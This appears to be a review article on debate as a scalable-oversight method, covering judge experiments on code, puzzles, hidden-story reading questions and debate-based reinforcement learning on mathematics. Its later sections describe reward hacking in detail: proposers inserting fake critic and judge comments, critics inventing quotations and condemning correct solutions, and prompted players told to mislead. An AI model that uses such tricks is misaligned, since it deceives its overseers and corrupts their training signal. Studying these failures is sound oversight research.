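To measure the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts and answer a questionnaire about each one. Judges passed if they had done their own work, such as tracing the code or deriving the puzzle's rule, and failed if they had only restated what the debaters said. The table shows how often judges passed when their verdict was correct.

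| Debater and judge | Lone judge | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

With gpt-oss, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues conclude that this judge treated the critic's statement as testimony to summarise and weigh, when it should have verified it.

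However, the gpt-oss judge's macro-F1 barely changed even though the judge did far less checking. The checking rates also cover only correct verdicts, so they can't show whether checking made a verdict more likely to be correct. The judge may also have had little to check, since the critic's opening in the blocked-points debate was the single word "disagree". If its openings were often like that, the low checking rate after an opening alone is due more to the critic than to the judge.

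The labels are uncertain. No person checked a sample of them, and Claude Opus, which assigned them, could have graded some models' writing more generously than others'. In the pairing that scored almost 100% throughout, it was grading another Claude model. Each rate for the programming tasks also has a margin of roughly 10 to 13 points, but a drop from 82% to 16% is too large to be sampling noise.

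A bigger problem is that the two conditions always held or failed together. No pairing combined a clearly better critic with a judge that seldom checked. The experiment with the stronger Qwen judge gives some separate support to the critic-judge gap, but nothing comparable isolates the effect of checking.

The gains look much as they would if the judges had copied the critic. A judge that always repeats the critic's verdict gets the critic's macro-F1, so its score rises by exactly the critic-judge gap. In the three pairings where debate helped, the gain from the critic's opening was within about two points of that gap. The gap is therefore less of a discovery than it first seems, since any judge that defers to a better classifier will improve.

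Elasky and colleagues partly conceded this in June, writing that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping" despite instructions to verify. For the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall, the share of answers of a given kind that it identifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Pure copying would give 1 and 0, so the judge did reject some bad advice. Copying may not explain the whole gap, because the critic tends to be wrong on harder questions, where the judge would do worse anyway. The judge and critic also come from the same model family and may miss the same errors.

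In the puzzle with two copies, the judge improved on the critic's verdict by following up one of the critic's observations. It is unclear how often this happened. The judge scored about as well as the critic overall, so it must also have got some cases wrong that the critic got right, roughly offsetting any such successes.

### One critique did as much as a full debate

Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict after the critic's opening as after the full debate on 94% to 99% of tasks. With the larger Qwen models, stopping after the critic's opening scored 0.85, compared with 0.83 for the full debate, and used about half as many tokens. With Opus, stopping there reduced the cost per puzzle from $1.55 to about $0.76.

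Only the smaller Qwen judge changed its verdicts often. After rebuttals, it switched 104 of 988 answers from reject to accept and 28 from accept to reject. These changes didn't improve its score.

The rules may have made the later speeches less useful. Neither side could change its position, and in the tree debate the critic found a real fault after it had agreed with the program. A critic free to retract could have reported it. The experiment therefore shows little about rebuttals in which debaters may concede a point. It also tested only the labelling of finished answers, and extra rounds may help more or less when debaters are in training.

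Another possible explanation for the gains is that debate uses more computation. Elasky and colleagues tested this on the two Qwen pairings by adding a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own program without seeing the first one's work. The judge ruled on each program separately. With the larger models, two consultants scored 0.717 and one scored 0.695, a difference of 2.1 points that was not statistically significant. With the smaller models, two consultants scored 5.6 points lower than one, a statistically significant difference.

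Both results are well below the 0.83 that the larger models reached with debate, so adding a second advocate helped less than adding a critic. But the second consultant never looked at the first one's program. A fairer test of the computing explanation would let the judge examine the same program several times or for longer. Elasky and colleagues did not run the test on the puzzles either.

### A critic that does not have to attack

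The critic in these experiments had no reason to mislead the judge. Elasky and colleagues told it that the review was collaborative, that both sides could win, and that it would lose if it disagreed with a program the judge found correct. They chose this design to make the comparison with consultancy fair, since the consultant also argued for an answer it believed. Julian objected that the result "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a grading model with added steps, and that research on supervision should test opponents who try to win.

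The objection has merit because the judge did about as well as the critic wherever debate helped. Someone who trusted the critic could ask it directly whether the answer was right, without a judge. Debate is supposed to work when nobody can trust either debater, and these experiments did not create that situation. Elasky and colleagues agree that their format is not adversarial and plan to train models in both adversarial and non-adversarial debate.

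Even the cooperative critics sometimes raised false objections to correct answers. This happened with 0.8% to 1.7% of all puzzle answers and 3.0% to 10.7% of all programs. Elasky and colleagues suggest that an invented rule is hard to defend when several examples contradict it, whereas an invented trace of a program looks plausible to a judge that cannot run the code. A critic rewarded for winning would have reason to produce more such traces. The same might be true of open-ended work such as research proposals, which may have no examples or code to expose a false objection. The team has not yet tested this kind of work.

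## Reading questions with and without a hidden passage

In the programming and puzzle experiments, the judge could read everything the critic could. Most of the earlier evidence for debate comes from experiments in which the debaters have read a story and the judge has not. The questions usually come from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. People can usually answer the questions if they read the whole story, but skimming it is often not enough.

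Between 2022 and 2024, experiments with these questions produced conflicting results on whether debate helps. The experiments differed in how much of the story the judge could see, how well the debaters argued, and what the researchers compared debate with.

### Arguments alongside the story

The first experiment found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 paid writers argued for a right or wrong answer in at most 500 characters and supported it with one to three short extracts from the story. The judges, 194 crowdworkers, chose between two answers after seeing a case for each, and could open the story for only 90 seconds. On other questions, they had the story and the extracts without the arguments, or the story alone.

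Judges were more accurate when they had the extracts, but adding the arguments did not help. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had both fooled hurried readers and seemed the most tempting to careful readers. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts added, and 71.7% with both extracts and arguments. In a survey afterwards, about a quarter of the workers who replied said they mistrusted the arguments and had ignored them.

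Each writer had argued without responding to the other side, so nobody had pointed out the faults in misleading arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) therefore added rebuttals by hired writers to the existing arguments. Sixteen judges, selected for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and rebuttals, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the scoring rewarded them for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, they were wrong 13.7% of the time without arguments and 13.3% with them.

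In both experiments, the judges who saw no arguments still saw the extracts that writers on both sides had picked. The comparison therefore measures the effect of removing only the arguments, not the effect of removing the writers, which would take away the extracts too.

### Taking the story away from the judge

Michael and colleagues gave the judge access to the story only through the debaters. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of certified quotation. The judge could ask questions between rounds and decided when to stop, but lost points for each extra round.

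Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The experiment did not test judges working alone. But in 91% of debates, judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so without help they would have done little better than guessing.

Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons debate worked here when it had failed before. The judge now depended on the debaters for evidence, could question them, and could always ask for another round, so a debater who lied had to expect a rebuttal. The new design changed all of these at once, so the results can't show which mattered most.

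In the error analysis, human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent in a debate would have had every reason to quote.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Human judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended a right one. It was also a poor debater. About 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% for people. An opponent adds little if judges can already tell when a consultant is lying, or if the opponent can't find the evidence against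 the lies.

### What a verified quotation proves

A judge who can't see the story needs some assurance that the debaters haven't made up their quotations. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a simple program to check them. The debater marks text as a quotation, and the program searches the story for the same string of words, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. It then labels the quotation as verified or unverified, and the judge is told to trust only verified ones.

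Suppose the story contains these lines:

> Mara told the guard that she had never seen the key. He let her pass. On the stairs she took it from her sleeve and laughed.

The question is whether Mara had the key when she met the guard. A debater arguing that she did not quotes "she had never seen the key". The program labels this as verified, because those six words occur in the story in that order. But that is what Mara told the guard, and she was lying. The debater could also quote "He let her pass", which the program would verify even though it doesn't answer the question. If the debater changed one word of the first quotation and wrote "she had never touched the key", the program would label it as unverified.

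The opponent can reply with another verified quotation, "On the stairs she took it from her sleeve". The judge has to work out that "it" means the key and that Mara's statement was false. The first debater may say that "it" was a letter, and the opponent can quote all three sentences to show that they mention no letter. The program checks only that the quoted words are in the story. The judge relies on the opponent to supply what the first debater left out, and still has to interpret the quotations. In a consultancy on the same question, a consultant defending the wrong answer would not quote the line about the sleeve.

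Khan and colleagues measured how much the quotations mattered by running debates with quotations alone, with arguments alone, and with both. Model judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. The main experiments used both because people find the combination more natural to read.

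### More persuasive models

Khan and colleagues also got results from model debaters, which the earlier GPT-4 experiment had not. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a model without access to the story picked the one it rated most persuasive. This selection doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Debates lasted three rounds and had the same overall word limit as consultancies.

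| Judge | Lone judge | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human results for debate and consultancy come from 21 judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The 60% for people without help comes from a separate test on 24 other questions, so the gain over that baseline is less exact. A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between a model judge with no help and one with full access.

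Debate's advantage over consultancy was 10 points for human judges, the same as in the experiment with human debaters. It was 22 points for the model judge, but much of that may reflect a weakness in the judge. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, this was the judge mentioned earlier that accepted what a consultant argued roughly 90% of the time.

As the debaters became better at persuading the judge, its verdicts became more accurate, because the improvement helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. The judge became less accurate when consultants became more persuasive. Julian Michael, who had led the earlier study, told Quanta Magazine that the models were now "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results".

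The debaters still missed useful evidence. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer chose its quotations badly. Letting people question the debaters did not improve accuracy, and model judges did best after only one or two rounds.

Khan and colleagues had first tried debate without a hidden text. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods. Debates between GPT-4 models did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, either. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 wasn't good enough at weighing arguments. They recommended QuALITY for further experiments, partly because a judge without the story can't ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge.

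### Nine tasks with one set of debaters

Kenton and colleagues then compared tasks with and without hidden text, using the same debater for both. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

In three reading tasks, only the debaters saw the article, and a program checked their quotations. In five other tasks, the debaters and the judge saw the same text. In one of these, the judge chose between two Python programs written to solve a school mathematics problem. In another, the judge had to decide which of two chains of logical reasoning was correct. The other three tested knowledge of science, common misconceptions and a range of academic subjects. The ninth task combined text with images, which the judge could also see.

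| Tasks | Debate against assigned consultancy | Debate against direct answering |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a hidden article | More accurate | More accurate for three judges, no better for Gemma 7B |
| Mathematics and code, logic, knowledge | More accurate | More accurate for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Pro 1.0, less accurate for Gemma 7B and Pro 1.5 |
| Images | More accurate | No clear difference for Pro 1.5, the only judge tested |

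Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges for the tasks with nothing hidden. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself. The gain for GPT-3.5 was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but it was one of many comparisons, so it could be due to chance. The image task had no weaker judge, and its comparison with consultancy is less certain because the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the difference was significant.

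Even on the reading tasks, every judge did better by reading the article than by following a debate about it. This shows that the debaters did not pass on everything useful, but it doesn't count against using debate when the source is too long or too technical for the judge to read.

Kenton and colleagues also read 12 debates on the logic task in which Pro 1.5, the strongest judge, chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and often the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the winner's argument. Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict tended to make them less accurate.

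### When the consultant chooses its side

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but the sides were assigned, which handicaps a consultant by making it defend the wrong answer half the time. Researchers assign sides so that the judge can't score well merely by agreeing, and so that both methods start from even odds.

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed a stronger baseline. Developers train the consultant to pick a side and argue for it as convincingly as possible. After training, they take the side it picks as the answer. The hope is that the truth is usually easier to argue for, so even a consultant trained only to persuade will choose it.

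Open consultancy magnifies any small difference in how often the judge accepts arguments for right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts the best argument for the right answer 90% of the time and the best argument for the wrong one 80% of the time. With assigned sides, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 20% of wrong ones, so it is right 55% of the time. An open consultant that knows these odds always picks the right answer, because the judge is more likely to accept it. Taking the consultant's choice as the answer then gives 100% accuracy, even though the judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. If the two percentages were swapped, assigned consultancy would be right 45% of the time and open consultancy never.

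A commenter on Roger's post objected that the truth may have no such advantage when the judge hears only one side. Someone could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who read only one of them might accept it. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them, and each side can attack the other's argument.

Kenton and colleagues tested a simpler form of open consultancy, without training the consultant or running new consultations. They selected the existing transcripts in which the assigned answer was the one the model would have chosen on its own, and still counted the judge's verdict as the result. For open debate, they used the existing debates and recorded which debater was defending the model's own answer.

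Judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate on the reading tasks, and about equally accurate with both on the other tasks. Debate's advantage in overall accuracy had therefore come from the assignment of sides. As described earlier, judges still noticed more of the model's wrong answers with debate, but they also rejected some right ones. The directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes, because Kenton and colleagues corrected the results after Roger questioned them.

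Which effect matters more depends on how often the model is right. Suppose an opponent makes the judge reject another 5% of the right answers and another 30% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, the judge loses 4.5 correct verdicts in every 100 questions and gains 3. If the model is right 70% of the time, the judge loses 3.5 and gains 9. In a reading test, a model that has read the article is closer to the first case, while models that need supervision on hard questions may be closer to the second.

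### Hidden evidence and better reasoning

Debate could help a judge by giving it evidence it lacks, or by helping it reason about evidence it already has. The reading experiments mostly support the first explanation. Parrish and colleagues found that extracts helped and arguments did not. In Khan's experiment, quotations alone worked better than quotations with arguments. Both Khan and Kenton found that debate clearly improved on an unaided judge when the text was hidden, but helped little or not at all when the judge could read it.

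The opponent still matters under this explanation. In Michael's experiment, judges saw an average of only 3.5% of the story in human debates and 5.8% in consultancies, yet they were more accurate in the debates. They needed the evidence that one side would have preferred to leave out, and more evidence from a single advocate didn't make up for its absence.

Two advocates who never respond to each other can supply much of that evidence. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge sees a separate one-sided case for each answer. On easier questions, judges' accuracy was 73.5% with a single consultant, 82.2% with two separate cases and 82.5% with debate. On harder ones, it was 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. The second case accounts for nearly all of debate's gain over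 a single consultant on the easier questions and about 60% of it on the harder ones. Rebuttals may not explain the rest, because judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates.

Evidence that debate improves reasoning has to come from tasks in which the judge can already see everything relevant. Until 2026 there was little such evidence beyond the small gain for GPT-3.5. Elasky and colleagues later found larger gains in code and puzzle experiments with nothing hidden, though judges could have reached better verdicts by merely copying a better critic, without improving their own reasoning.

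*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that a lone judge is a weak baseline when the text is hidden, because it has less information than the judge of a debate. Almost any method that reveals part of the text would then look successful. The paper proposes the agent score difference, a measure that compares how well a system does by telling the truth with how well it does by deceiving the judge. A method that gives the judge more text but rewards lying as much as honesty would score badly.

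*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reran debates based on Kenton's design with models of many strengths. The strength of the judge and the debaters affected the results in similar ways on QuALITY, where the judge can't see the story, and on the logic task, where nothing is hidden. Their strength made little difference on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. Kenton and colleagues had warned that models may already know many of the BoolQ answers, so hiding the article doesn't reliably keep the judge uninformed. Carro and colleagues measure how much each judge knows before the debate, rather than relying on a hidden text.

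*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves that when the judge is weak and the two systems know how far to trust their own answers, letting them resolve their disagreement cooperatively gives better results than having them compete. In its model, the judge almost always accepts an answer on which both systems agree. If both make the same mistake, the judge will accept it, and there is no opponent to quote the line that would expose it.

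## Debate as the training reward in mathematics

Most of the experiments so far measured how well a judge labels existing answers. In training, each label becomes a reward, and the model shifts toward answers that earn more reward. Training is a harder test of the judge because the model can come to earn most of its reward from a mistake that the judge rarely makes on ordinary answers.

Suppose a model writes careful solutions to mathematics problems and gets 65% of them right. The judge accepts 90% of the right solutions and 30% of the wrong ones, so it labels 83% correctly. One solution in a hundred is a bluff, which is right only half the time but sounds so confident that the judge accepts 95% of bluffs, right or wrong. Bluffs are too rare to have much effect on the judge's measured accuracy. But if the reward is 1 for an accepted solution and 0 for a rejected one, a bluff receives 0.95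 on average and a careful solution only 0.69, so training makes bluffs more common. Once nearly every solution is a bluff, the average reward has risen to about 0.95, but only about half of the solutions are right, and the same judge now labels only about half of them correctly.

A critic is supposed to expose such bluffs, but its own reward also depends on the verdict, so it may learn to bluff too.

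### Training debaters on reading questions

The 2024 study by Arnesen and colleagues was the first to find that training models to win debates made a judge more accurate. The debates were about reading questions on a story hidden from the judge. A small Llama 3 model was first trained on transcripts of debates by people and GPT-4, then debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side.

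Self-play raised the model's estimated win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and judges became 4 points more accurate. Training also made consultants more persuasive (the judge sided with them 50% of the time, up from 36%), but the judge's accuracy did not improve. After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. A second judge, not used in training, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the first judge did but agreed with it much less about the consultants, who had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge.

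Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side. Their results therefore show that the debates became more informative, but not that the model would answer questions better outside a debate.

### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a training experiment that measured the answers themselves. They trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged during training. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The larger model started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

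They compared three protocols:

- **Solution only.** The proposer writes a solution and the judge rules on it. This is ordinary RLAIF.
- **With a critique.** A critic reads the solution and comments on it before the judge rules.
- **With a rebuttal.** The proposer also replies to the critic before the judge rules.

The judge votes eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of votes that accept the solution, and the critic's reward is 1 - r. One model is trained in both roles, with a different prompt for each. Both players reason before they write, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning. Critiques and rebuttals are limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and a player that exceeds the limit loses some reward.

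The judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a flawed argument can still end in the right number. So even if the critic exposes a bad step, the judge may have to work out the answer itself. Kenton and colleagues point out that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that the judge only has to check one small step.

### Measuring the judge

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) tracked how well the judge was doing. It combines four counts: correct solutions that the judge accepts (TP) or rejects (FN), and incorrect solutions that it accepts (FP) or rejects (TN).

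MCC = (TP × TN - FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge that guesses scores about 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores -1. The table shows three invented judges, each ruling on 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones.

| Judge | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 81% | 0.53 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 69 | 1 | 27 | 3 | 72% | 0.20 |
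| Fooled by the critic | 28 | 42 | 3 | 27 | 55% | 0.30 |

Like macro-F1, MCC penalises a judge that accepts nearly everything. The judge fooled by the proposer is still 72% accurate, but its MCC has dropped by more than half. MCC also falls when a critic gets the judge to reject correct solutions, so it can reveal hacking by either player.

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training, but MCC can also fall because the proposer improves. If the judge in the first row kept accepting 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones while the share of correct solutions rose from 70% to 90%, its MCC would drop to 0.42. A fall in MCC is therefore stronger evidence of hacking when the proposer's accuracy falls too, as it did in the solution-only runs.

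### A small gain that lasted

On problems held out from training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with solutions only and at 74.7% with a critique. Training on the answer key (RLVR) reached 77.3%. Compared with solutions only, adding a critic raised accuracy by 2.1 points, or 45% of the 4.7-point gain from using the answer key.

The 45% is a rough figure because only one run used the answer key. If that run had peaked one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is the higher of the two, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

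How accuracy changed after the peak matters more than the two-point gain. The researchers could find the peaks only because they had the answer key. A developer without one would see only the reward, which kept rising in the solution-only runs while accuracy fell, and would have no reason to stop at 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy took longer to peak but then stayed near that level, so the developer would not need to know exactly when to stop. This matters most for work that has no answer key, such as Kenton and colleagues' example of a coding agent that should write maintainable code and not just code that passes tests.

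The solution-only proposer learned crude tricks, such as declaring problems flawed, using authoritative language, and writing comments in the voice of the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions included such comments by the time training was 30% complete. Over the same training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One of these solutions is to a problem about a boss who adds letters 1 to 9, in order, to the top of a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary always types the letter on top, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon, and answered 128. But the secretary might type letter 7 before letter 9 arrives, or might have typed letter 9 in the morning, and the right answer is 704. The proposer then wrote imaginary reviews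 of its own work, including "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic's name in the prompts) and "Logic is clean". The judge accepted the solution. A critic could have refuted it with one example, the order 7, 9.

Critics did find errors like this in the debate runs. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and answered about 15.86, close enough to the true minimum of about 15.97 to look plausible. The critic, limited to 100 words, objected that no permitted numbers give the proposer's value. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected the solution.

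Part of debate's advantage may come from slower training. To keep the two-player runs stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value. Only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Either change could delay hacking, and the paper reports no solution-only run at the lower rate. Some evidence suggests that slower training isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent, neither improved consistently after about 40% of the run, yet accuracy held up for the rest of it.

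Two ways of helping the judge without a critic both did worse than plain RLAIF. Showing the judge two solutions and having it choose the better one led to faster reward hacking. Having the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then declined more steeply.

Another experiment, which repeated the training with only 20% of the problems, suggests why tricks spread easily. When the reward came from the answer key, the model did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had trained on. When the reward came from a judge, the gap in reward between old and new problems was smaller. The researchers' explanation is that mathematical skills are often specific to a type of problem, while the model may be able to exploit a weakness in the judge on every problem.

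### A weaker judge and a second reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The judge could hardly solve a problem on its own, so it had to rely more on the debaters.

When this judge saw only solutions, the proposer learned to fool it very quickly. A critique slowed the decline, and a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, final answers were nearly as accurate as with the standard judge and a critique alone. The rebuttal had not helped the standard judge in preliminary runs, presumably because that judge already performed well enough without it.

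The proposer's rebuttals were flawed arguments that used bold text, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read. In one debate, the proposer solved a problem correctly, and the critic vaguely urged the judge to examine a derivative. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge checked the result and accepted it.

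### Players told to mislead

In another set of runs, the prompt told the proposer to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Accuracy was very low at first, and the deception was often clumsy. In one solution the proposer wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, the proposer learned to ignore the prompt and solve the problems, and accuracy rose to about the same peak as in the ordinary runs. With the standard judge, accuracy again stayed high for longer when there was a critic.

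Accuracy recovered without a critic too, so debate did not cause the recovery. Right answers won more often than wrong ones, and training reinforced whatever won. The researchers also told the critic to steer the weakened judge to the wrong verdict. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's accuracy peaked at about the usual level.

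Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild stress test. Training can easily override a prompt because the model still produces some right answers, which earn reward. A model that had acquired a goal of its own might mislead the judge only where it expected to succeed.

### How critics exploited the judge

Debate worked in these experiments only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early runs without word limits, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. The proposer also learns nothing when the critic always wins, because right and wrong solutions both get no reward. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless something restrains them.

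A word limit fixed this, but 100 words may be too few for a critic to explain a subtle error to a judge that doesn't see it, though they are enough to name a false step. Even at 150 words, critics became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

The critic's default prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but later it rarely conceded anything, because every vote for the proposer reduced its reward. It behaved the same way when the prompt asked for the strongest case against the solution. Some of its objections were genuine, such as pointing out skipped steps, but others were quibbles about wording, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

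With the weakened judge and no rebuttal, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the proposer's solution or claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and it put its claims in bold or capitals. The judge was easily swayed, even though it could have checked the quotations against the solution in front of it, as programs in the reading experiments did automatically.

The researchers also tested whether a critic could learn to persuade the judge of the truth. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. Elasky and colleagues had found that debate helps a judge only if the critic is the better classifier, but a critic that classifies solutions correctly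 may still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its mind.

### When accuracy rose and the judge got worse

*RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar but smaller experiment. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems were the harder ones in MATH, a public set of competition questions. The critic spoke once, after the solution, in one version, while in the other the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again.

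Accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, debate did better than consultancy and worse than training on the answer key. But after about 50 training steps with the longer debates, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer debates, it first called the solution correct, then attacked it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. A stronger judge, Qwen3-30B itself, resisted this better, but it also rejected more and more correct solutions.

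The proposer's accuracy can still rise under such a judge because training only requires right solutions to earn more than wrong ones. In the table above, the judge that the critic has fooled accepts 40% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, so a right solution earns 30 points more on average. The judge that the proposer has fooled is more accurate overall, but it accepts 99% of right solutions and 90% of wrong ones, so a right solution earns only 9 points more. A critic that makes the judge too harsh can therefore harm training less than a proposer that makes it too lenient. The harsh judge would still be a poor choice for anyone who wanted to use its verdicts directly.

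Wells and colleagues blame their rules, which give the critic no incentive to be honest and always give it the last word. But DeepMind's critique-only debates had both features, and the judge still performed well, so these features can't fully explain the difference.

Another explanation, from Kenton and colleagues, is that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge the answers. This could well matter, because if 90% of solutions are right, a critic can win honestly only 10% of the time and has to mislead the judge to win more often. If 65% are right, it can win 35% of the time by exposing real errors.

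Word limits are at least as plausible a cause. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens for each piece of text, or very roughly 570 words, well above DeepMind's limit of 150 words. When Kenton and colleagues ran debates without word limits, their critic also came to dominate, on harder problems and with a better judge. The judge's strength probably contributed too, since both teams found weaker judges easier to mislead. Nobody has yet changed one of these factors while keeping the others fixed.

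The results from Wells and colleagues are also preliminary. Their plots show a single random seed per protocol, and they had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy. Consultancy did not collapse in their runs as plain RLAIF did at DeepMind, so the runs may have been too short to show the main problem debate is supposed to prevent. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising critics for objections that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would make the protocol robust or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

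### Picking the best of many samples

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at the research group Arcadia Alignment drew many responses from a model and kept those that did best with the judge, as a substitute for training the model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge, a smaller Qwen model, estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

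Best-of-n selection draws n responses at random and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the judge ranks N solutions from worst (1) to best (N), the chance of selecting the solution at rank k is (k/N)^n - ((k - 1)/N)^n. With 50 solutions and n = 10, this method selects the judge's top-ranked solution 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single random draw. The critic can use the same method to choose the critique that most lowers the judge's estimate. Researchers can therefore strengthen either player separately, which is hard to do in training.

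The tests covered 28 questions: programming problems, grid puzzles and proofs in the formal language Lean. On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. Choosing the strongest critique instead of a random one made almost no difference on average. A rebuttal improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but reduced it on Lean proofs. Giving the solver more time to think worked less well than debate on programs and puzzles, but better on the proofs.

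In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that averaging the judge's estimate over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while searching for the most damaging critique helped very little, except on programs when the proposer could reply. So much of debate's benefit here may come from reducing noise in the judge's estimate, which doesn't require an opponent that tries to win.

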